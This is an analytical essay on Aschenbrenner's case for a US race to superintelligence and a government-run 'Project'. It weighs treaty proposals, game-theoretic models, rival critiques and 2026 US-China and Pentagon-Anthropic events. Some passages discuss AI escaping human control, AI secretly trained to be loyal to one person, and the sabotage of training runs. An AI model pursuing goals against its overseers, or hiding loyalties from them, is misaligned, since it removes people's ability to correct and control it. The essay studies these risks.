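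Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty on AI would be fragile because a few months' head start might be decisive. He compares it to an agreement to eliminate all nuclear weapons, under which the first country to rebuild a small arsenal could threaten everyone else. The deep cuts that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the 1980s were much less fragile because each side kept thousands of warheads. If one had cheated by building more, it would have gained little, since the other could still have destroyed it. He adds that the naval limits agreed after the First World War made matters less stable, and that climate treaties, which should be far easier, have a poor record.

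The argument is strong, but a cheat would gain less than it implies. A cheat's head start is roughly the time before the other side finds out and restarts its own work. Suppose a secret project needs 12 months to reach superintelligence, inspectors discover it after three, and the rival resumes at once. The cheat is then three months ahead, with nine months of work still to do. Three months might be enough on Aschenbrenner's assumptions, but the example shows that a treaty would need quick detection and a halt that begins well before superintelligence is within reach.

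Aschenbrenner instead proposes that the United States negotiate with China from a position of strength, once it is clear that the United States will win. The United States would offer noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and China would accept limits on dangerous technology and rules on safety. He sees a precedent in nuclear nonproliferation, where the United States offered help with civilian nuclear technology and backed the arrangement with military power.

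Nuclear history gives this plan little support. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, twice as long as the lead Aschenbrenner calls healthy, and the Soviet Union still rejected its plan for international control. The two countries drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and it came in 1968, when both had large arsenals. Aschenbrenner could answer that superintelligence would give the leader far more leverage than a few dozen atomic bombs did. But then China would have to trust a promise of noninterference from a country that would soon be able to disarm it.

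### Whether anyone could control what the winner builds

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, agrees with much of the essays. In a response to them, he put superintelligence 5 to 15 years away rather than 50 and said AI companies should guard their secrets far better. But he doubts that the winner could control it, writing that controllable superintelligence is a much more speculative idea than superintelligence itself. Aschenbrenner concedes that the field has only half-developed ideas for alignment and that "muddling through" is "in some sense a terrible plan". Bensinger concludes that whoever builds superintelligence with present knowledge will probably kill everyone, including themselves.

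On this view, the United States should lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people until the science is radically different. As a first step, Bensinger would confine frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters, with the same terms for every country that signs and no exceptions for governments. Work would continue, but it would become possible to halt it.

A commenter defended Aschenbrenner by arguing that a ban would require more of governments than his plan does. Every important country would have to be convinced that AI will probably kill everyone, which the commenter considered wildly improbable, and a small lapse in enforcement could be catastrophic. The commenter thought it more realistic to make institutions somewhat more sensitive to risk and hope that they learn in time.

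Bensinger replied that Aschenbrenner's plan needs several scientific breakthroughs within a few years, in a field where progress has been slow. It also needs a large government bureaucracy to make a long series of correct technical decisions, which he compares to opening a combination lock with 30 digits. If superintelligence turned out to need less computing power than expected, the United States could do everything right and still lose its monopoly. A ban would require governments to do something they do often, and they would not need to get the details exactly right.

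Bensinger is right that forbidding something is simpler than inventing something, but governments usually ban things that earn little money or that few people want. A ban on superintelligence would have to hold across rival powers indefinitely, while Aschenbrenner's plan needs one government to be exceptionally competent for a few years. Cheaper training would hurt both plans because it would make illegal projects easier to hide. Another commenter asked advocates of a treaty to work out who would run the international body and what would happen when the United States and China disagreed.

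Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He says his conclusion depends on how difficult alignment is and how hopeless the alternatives to a race are. Aschenbrenner treats alignment as an engineering problem. Mowshowitz gives that view about a 20 percent chance of being right, and believes that people must solve a much harder problem at the first attempt. He says many of his own conclusions would change if he shared Aschenbrenner's confidence about alignment, and that the same would be true of Aschenbrenner if he shared Mowshowitz's doubts.

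Aschenbrenner and Mowshowitz corresponded about a draft of the review, and Mowshowitz found their views "a lot closer" than he had realised. Both think that rushing to superintelligence without solving alignment ends in disaster by default, and that a close race almost certainly ends badly. Aschenbrenner told him that he did not mean America should do everything in its power to win. He wants a single national project with good security because it would be able to slow down. Mowshowitz still thinks this path dooms humanity too often, but admits that better plans are hard to find. He also warns that believing a race is inevitable can help cause one.

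Aschenbrenner expects American leaders to be more careful than Chinese ones. Mowshowitz is about 70 percent confident of that, but much less confident that the Americans would be careful enough.

### How a race could defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues against the race while accepting its premise that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper also assumes that governments understand this. China would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project finished. It could limit the attack to cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that Washington would not respond with nuclear weapons.

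Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States has no rival to race. The United States might keep its progress secret, but that is unlikely for a project of that size. Or China might believe it could still win, but then the race is close and there is no time left for safety work. The last case is the most damaging to Aschenbrenner's argument, because a healthy lead gives China the strongest reason to strike. Good security increases the danger, because China has less reason to bomb the technology if it can steal it.

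Their evidence that a rival would actually attack is weaker. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind in AI regularly went to war, but the players risked nothing. Aschenbrenner mentions the danger of sabotage and the chance that the race will coincide with a crisis over Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a war over Taiwan more likely.

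If the military premise is true, alignment is also harder. A lead is decisive only if AI improves too fast for others to catch up, and the faster it improves, the less time researchers have to replace control methods that stop working. Katzke and Futerman also doubt that American democracy would survive winning the race.

They conclude that the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other also holds back, and races only out of fear. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country keeps its word. Restraint is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1−p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better whenever p is above one in nine,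 so even poor verification would be enough.

That result depends on valuing a lone victory at 2 points. If it were worth 9, each side would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would cooperate. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner would choose a high number because he thinks an American victory could secure peace and freedom for a long time, while Bensinger would choose a number close to zero.

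In another example in the same paper, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if America does not. If American leaders consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build. To change their minds, a treaty would have to bring the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent, whereas in the points example that chance could be as high as almost 89 percent.

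Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could meet a demanding standard. Treaties work best when the military form of a technology is easy to tell from the civilian form and is not integrated into the economy. General AI meets neither condition, but they argue that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which would be visible to satellites. Satellites can find such sites, but Cottier and Bye's wide range for Huawei's data centre shows how rough an estimate from orbit can be. Katzke and Futerman also concede that better algorithms could shrink the necessary data centres. At the sixfold yearly gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimate, a training run that fills a one-gigawatt site today would need only about 28 megawatts in two years. That is a good reason to negotiate early and to doubt that inspectors could rely on satellites to police a ban for decades.

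### The disagreement in numbers

Some invented numbers make the crux easier to see. Let a controlled American victory be worth 1 and a loss of control 0. The United States wins the race with probability w. An American winner keeps control with probability s, a Chinese winner with probability s′, and a controlled Chinese victory is worth a. Racing is then worth

w·s + (1−w)·s′·a.

An attempt to negotiate a halt succeeds with probability h, and success also counts as 1. If the attempt fails, the countries race later, perhaps with a smaller American lead, and that race is worth f. Seeking a halt is therefore worth

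h + (1−h)·f.

Every row of the table uses w = 0.8, a = 0.3 and h = 0.2. The last column gives the chance of success above which seeking a halt is the better choice.

| Invented case | s | s′ | f | Racing | Seeking a halt | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control is likely | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Control is uncertain | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Control is unlikely | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

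A treaty is equally hard to get in all three rows, but the better choice depends on how likely control of superintelligence is to succeed. Someone who expects control to be easy can reasonably keep racing unless a treaty is more likely than not. Someone who expects control to fail should try for a treaty even at one chance in 40. The middle row uses Mowshowitz's 40 percent, which he gave for a leader with years to spare, so it makes racing look better than it would with today's smaller lead.

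The value of beating China also depends on control. Raising w from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.07 in the top row and less than 0.01 in the bottom row.

The formula overstates the value of a halt by counting success as a perfect outcome, although a halt would postpone the benefits of superintelligence and need policing for years. It also overstates the value of racing, because it leaves out war. If every race, now or later, carried a chance of a ruinous war worth 0, that chance would have to be about 39 percent before seeking a halt became better in the top row. Someone as hopeful about alignment as Aschenbrenner would therefore change their mind only if the war that Katzke and Futerman fear were quite likely.

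### Talks and warnings in late 2026

Washington and Beijing have recently taken small steps towards cooperation on AI. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026), but China's record of the meeting gives little detail. Trump also said they had not defined what the minimum guardrails would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026).

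The clearest commitment concerns weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi wanted a human involved in any major military operation (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how this would work.

This is some evidence against Aschenbrenner, who expected a deal only after China knew that it had lost. But a rule about who orders an attack limits how countries use AI, not whether they build it. Breaking that rule would give no country a head start towards superintelligence, so compliance would not show that countries would also keep to a halt on development, when they could gain a lead by breaking it. Bessent said in the same interview that American companies must keep their lead, and Washington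 had tightened its chip restrictions three days before the summit. In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

An article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, bears more directly on his reasoning. Published shortly before the summit, it warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Aschenbrenner had assumed that a government alarmed enough to want safety would be equally eager to win. If Sheehan is also right that China's leaders are not yet racing for AGI, a government can become alarmed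 before it starts racing, and the best time to negotiate may be before the two sides race in earnest.

However, the article doesn't change policy or call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion. In September, Chinese officials had dismissed American talk of extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). But *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), also in The Straits Times, reports that policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks. Meanwhile, the Chinese developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

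Governments can prepare for a treaty without assuming there will be one. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND recommends that the United States keep its options open and develop technology for verifying possible agreements. This would suit Aschenbrenner's plan as well as Bensinger's, because the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China after winning the race would also need inspectors.

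## The forecast of a government-run project

Aschenbrenner doubts that private companies could keep a two-year lead or would use one wisely. In part IV of *Situational Awareness*, "The Project", he predicts that the US government will take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He writes that leaving it to a San Francisco start-up would be like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

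### A joint venture on the lines of defence contracting

Aschenbrenner thinks the government is more likely to form a joint venture with AI companies and cloud providers than to own the companies or employ their researchers. The relationship would resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The leading companies would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, because Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Once the danger had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, as Boeing sold the 707 airliner after building bombers.

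The government may already have the legal means to centralise frontier AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) points to the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president impose defence contracts on companies and control who gets essential supplies. The government could claim the computing power needed for frontier training, which would in effect ban such training elsewhere without nationalising any company.

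Aschenbrenner also wants an alliance of democracies. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other allies would contribute their industry. He expects the allies to act as a check on how America uses its power. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Roosevelt and Churchill secretly pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. This precedent is discouraging because Congress, largely unaware of the agreement, passed a law in 1946 that cut off most nuclear cooperation with Britain. Aschenbrenner does not specify the terms of his alliance, whereas Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty in plain English.

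Aschenbrenner's timetable depends on AI frightening officials into action. He expected AI to earn the big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by 2025 or 2026. He then expected the first terrifying demonstrations, perhaps a model that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems by itself. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington would turn "somber", and officials would ask whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The Project would be under way between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence would exist by 2030.

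Aschenbrenner uses the Covid pandemic as his model for how quickly this could happen. At the start of March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within weeks the country had shut down, and Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. That shows how fast a frightened Congress can appropriate trillions, but most of the money went to households, businesses and local governments, and distributing money is much simpler than running a research programme.

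The Manhattan Project was a research programme, but a far cheaper one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts its cost at 0.4 percent of US GDP. In an economy of about $30 trillion, $1 trillion would be about eight times that share. The full-scale bomb effort also began in December 1941, the month the attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the Second World War. Aschenbrenner's forecast depends on fear of a technology prompting a similar effort in peacetime.

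### Four reasons for government control

Aschenbrenner considers security alone a sufficient reason for a government-run project. He thinks no private company can withstand the full force of Chinese espionage without the intelligence agencies' help. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, accepts that companies need this help but argues that they need not merge to get it, because the government could provide strong security to several companies or require it of them. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would also be a more valuable target, so China might attack it earlier and harder.

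The timetable is another problem for the security argument. For *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that has advised the US government on AI risks, spent a year studying how a national project might operate and interviewed more than 100 specialists. They report that several teams have examined whether existing data centres could be made secure enough, and that the preliminary answer is no. The project would need a new one, designed for security from the start. But they think Congress would probably pay for all this only after demonstrations so alarming that it was too late to start securely. Aschenbrenner's forecast relies on such demonstrations. He says an earlier start would be better, but his account of how Washington works suggests the project would start late.

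His second reason is the chain of command. He argues that nobody would give Elon Musk final authority over the nuclear arsenal, and that superintelligence will at first be the most powerful weapon of all. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the US government for more than two centuries, but the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days. He adds in a footnote that a chief executive could overthrow the government without any employees' help, because AI would have replaced most of them.

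But that footnote applies equally to the head of a government project. Harris and Harris, who are sympathetic to the idea, warn that a political appointee on a four-year term might end up with more power than any leader in history. Forethought's researchers think a single project makes abuse of that power more likely. Rival developers have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a reason to expose it, and without them, someone could more easily train the AI to be secretly loyal to one person. Competition also gives companies a reason to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society access to powerful AI, while a project without competitors could keep those systems to itself.

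For these reasons Forethought tentatively concludes that a single project would probably do more harm than good, though its researchers call the question very unclear. They put the risk from misaligned AI below 10 percent and say that a higher estimate could change their answer.

Both groups propose safeguards. Forethought's include requiring the leading developer to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model. At the tenfold yearly growth that Aschenbrenner assumes, buyers would be about a year behind. The rule would limit the leader's power, but it would also give spies more copies to steal. Harris and Harris consulted nuclear specialists and consider the nuclear chain of command a useful example because it also has to balance security, speed and democratic accountability. In some circumstances base commanders can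 launch without waiting for the president, under additional checks, and the project would likewise have to decide which urgent decisions a few people may make alone. It would also need a way to check the instructions people give the AI, because they could ask a superintelligence for almost anything, whereas a missile operator decides little beyond where to aim and whether to fire. Harris and Harris also want overseers to talk directly to researchers, because AI companies often pass only selected information to officials.

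Aschenbrenner makes a good case against unsupervised chief executives, but it doesn't justify merging their companies. A government can supervise several separate developers, and each would still have an interest in reporting wrongdoing by the others or by the government.

He answers that alternative in his third reason, safety. He says regulation might suit slower progress, but that the intelligence explosion will be more like a war. He imagines officials with ambiguous test results deciding whether to delay a training run by three months, just as they learn from intelligence reports that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He thinks a single project could stop in a situation where competing companies might all keep going.

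A government could pause its own project, but Forethought notes that this would be politically hard if it had created the project to beat China. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that similar pressure might lead officials in a race for superintelligence to accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control. That is over 30,000 times the limit of three in a million that the physicist Arthur Compton set, before the first atomic test, for the risk that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Companies in a race are hardly more cautious, so this is a reason to distrust the race whether companies or a government run it.

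Aschenbrenner admits he is "not confident" that a government project would handle such decisions well. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists whom Harris and Harris consulted, including some inside the government, thought the government would be bad at running the project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit officials to high-level supervision and close monitoring of security, AI control and the chain of command. This is close to Aschenbrenner's contracting model, but it leaves the technical judgements he worries about largely to the companies.

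Aschenbrenner's fourth reason is that only a government, in his view, could lead the democracies through the dangerous years, protect data centres from attack and stop hostile states from using superintelligence of their own. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that the project would create much of the danger, because China would not wait quietly while the United States worked towards control over China at a desert compound visible to satellites.

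Hendrycks and colleagues expect a rival to start with spying and then move to sabotage. Insiders might tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade a training run so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, the rival could openly attack the cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, fire missiles. Burying the data centre would help little, since construction could take three to five times as long and the cost could reach several hundred billion dollars. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already exists and could keep the peace if each side knew that the other would sabotage any bid for dominance.

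Katzke and Futerman also expect attacks on a leading project, but they propose an agreement as the solution. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty would be ineffective without the threat of force. They even want the great powers to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 treaty on missile defence kept both superpowers vulnerable. Aschenbrenner demands that the data centres be fortified. He also expects strong incentives for first strikes, but he treats them as a danger that a strong project can withstand.

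Much of their objection also applies to private projects. If China would attack anyone close to superintelligence, it would attack a private company too, and Harris and Harris consider sabotage just as likely in that case. A merger would still raise the danger by announcing the government's intentions and putting the most important work in one place. Harris and Harris found that this concentration would be hard to avoid, because intelligence specialists told them that the links between scattered sites would be too vulnerable.

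It is also unclear whether sabotage would deter a determined government for long. A country can store copies of its model weights safely elsewhere, so losing a data centre would delay its work but not destroy the models it had already built. The attacker would have to judge when a project was becoming dangerous, and perhaps strike again whenever it recovered. Each strike would risk a war, which makes this standoff look less stable than the nuclear one.

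### A prediction that is also an argument

Aschenbrenner says his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", meaning that the government will take over whether or not anyone wants it to. Yet he spends much of the essay arguing that The Project is the only sane option and that, since it is coming anyway, it is better to start early. The argument for starting early depends on The Project being inevitable.

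His prediction is also easier to satisfy than it sounds, because he says that superintelligence will be a government project "in some form", and a set of large defence contracts might count. Forethought agrees that the government will probably want to be heavily involved, but doubts that this has to end in one project. Rising training costs can also reduce the number of developers without reducing it to one. Suppose a training run costs $40 billion and the resulting AI can earn $100 billion. Two companies that split the market would earn $50 billion each and still make a profit. They would lose money only if total revenue fell below $80 billion. Antitrust law also normally works against monopolies.

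Other critics go further and say the forecast could help bring about what it predicts. One draws on securitisation theory, from the field of international relations, which holds that something becomes a security issue only when a person with authority persuades an audience that it threatens their survival. The audience will then accept measures it would normally reject. In a doctoral thesis, the political scientist Nathan Sears studied ten threats to humanity, from atomic energy to the hole in the ozone layer, and found that the great powers tended to neglect the danger they shared when they saw a threat mainly as a contest for national survival. The critic concludes that Aschenbrenner encourages the race he says is coming by making China the enemy.

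The critic also doubts that a government project could easily pause and use its lead to work on safety. A government that has convinced itself it is in a race may be slow to notice that it has won. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after the German bomb effort had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist.

The policy record gives this criticism some support. On 19 November 2024, five months after the essays came out, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It was the first of 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Harris and Harris write that people in Silicon Valley had already discussed such a project for years, but they credit Aschenbrenner's essays with helping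 bring it into the mainstream.

Harris and Harris began their study by asking how to secure a project and concluded that security alone would not be enough. They say the United States would also have to delay China's progress and attack hostile spies from the first day. No national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia seriously. Harris and Harris still want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly so that America could choose not to build superintelligence, and they suggest developing technology to verify a future treaty.

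So far, however, the forecast has not been self-fulfilling. In February 2025, Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but the Trump administration and Congress preferred to leave AI companies mostly alone. Nearly two years later, Congress still has not created the programme that the Commission recommended. The critic had also argued that AGI might cost so much that only a frightened government would pay for it, in which case declining to start The Project would give the world more time. Private spending has undermined that argument and removed one of Aschenbrenner's reasons for expecting Congress to take part. Harris and Harris cite an estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI.

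### The record to December 2026

The US government came closest to taking control of an AI company in its dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use AI for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reports that on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to back down. If he refused, the Pentagon would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to adapt its model to the military's needs. Anthropic called the threats contradictory, since the Pentagon would be treating the company as a danger while calling its product indispensable.

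Trump considered an executive order to compel Anthropic to cooperate, according to a source quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. The Pentagon blacklisted the company instead. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the blacklisting covered only work done directly under Pentagon contracts and left most customers unaffected. The company later told a court that it had lost billions of dollars in business. On 25 September, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting two to one, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation.

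Aschenbrenner predicted this kind of conflict, in which officials refuse to let a company decide how the military uses AI. But the Pentagon wanted to control how a finished model was used, while his forecast is about who builds the next one. The dispute also ended with the government pushing a leading developer out of military work, whereas The Project would have drawn it in.

The dispute is also a small test of the argument about power. People who fear concentrated power can point out that a company was able to refuse, which it could hardly have done inside a merged national project. Those who trust the constitutional chain of command can answer that elected leaders, subject to the courts, should decide how the country fights. Yet having several companies did not prevent the military from getting AI. PBS carried an Associated Press report that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply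 a new internal military network. When suppliers compete, a company that refuses may lose a contract without changing what the government can do.

In October 2026 the White House took a step that looks more like Aschenbrenner's forecast. Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

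The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI partly as a security matter. But the task force's announced work is to consult AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). That work is very different from running a laboratory with its own researchers and chips.

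In November Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. This is weaker evidence against the forecast than it seems, because Aschenbrenner also thinks regulation is the wrong tool, and a president could reject rules for private companies and still start a public project. Better evidence is that major parts of The Project were still missing by early December 2026: the leading companies had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions for chips and power, and the democracies had not pooled their AI research. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be an odd step if it expected to be absorbed into a national project.

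The deadline is still up to two years away, and by Aschenbrenner's own account the atomic bomb project started slowly. After Einstein warned Roosevelt in 1939, the government set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which achieved little at first. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research money, and American officials ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible. The full-scale effort began 26 months after the committee's first meeting in October 1939. If The Project followed the Super Intelligence Force by the same interval, it would start in December 2028, at the very end of his forecast. However, the uranium committee was investigating a weapon from its first meeting, while Trump has not asked his task force to build anything.
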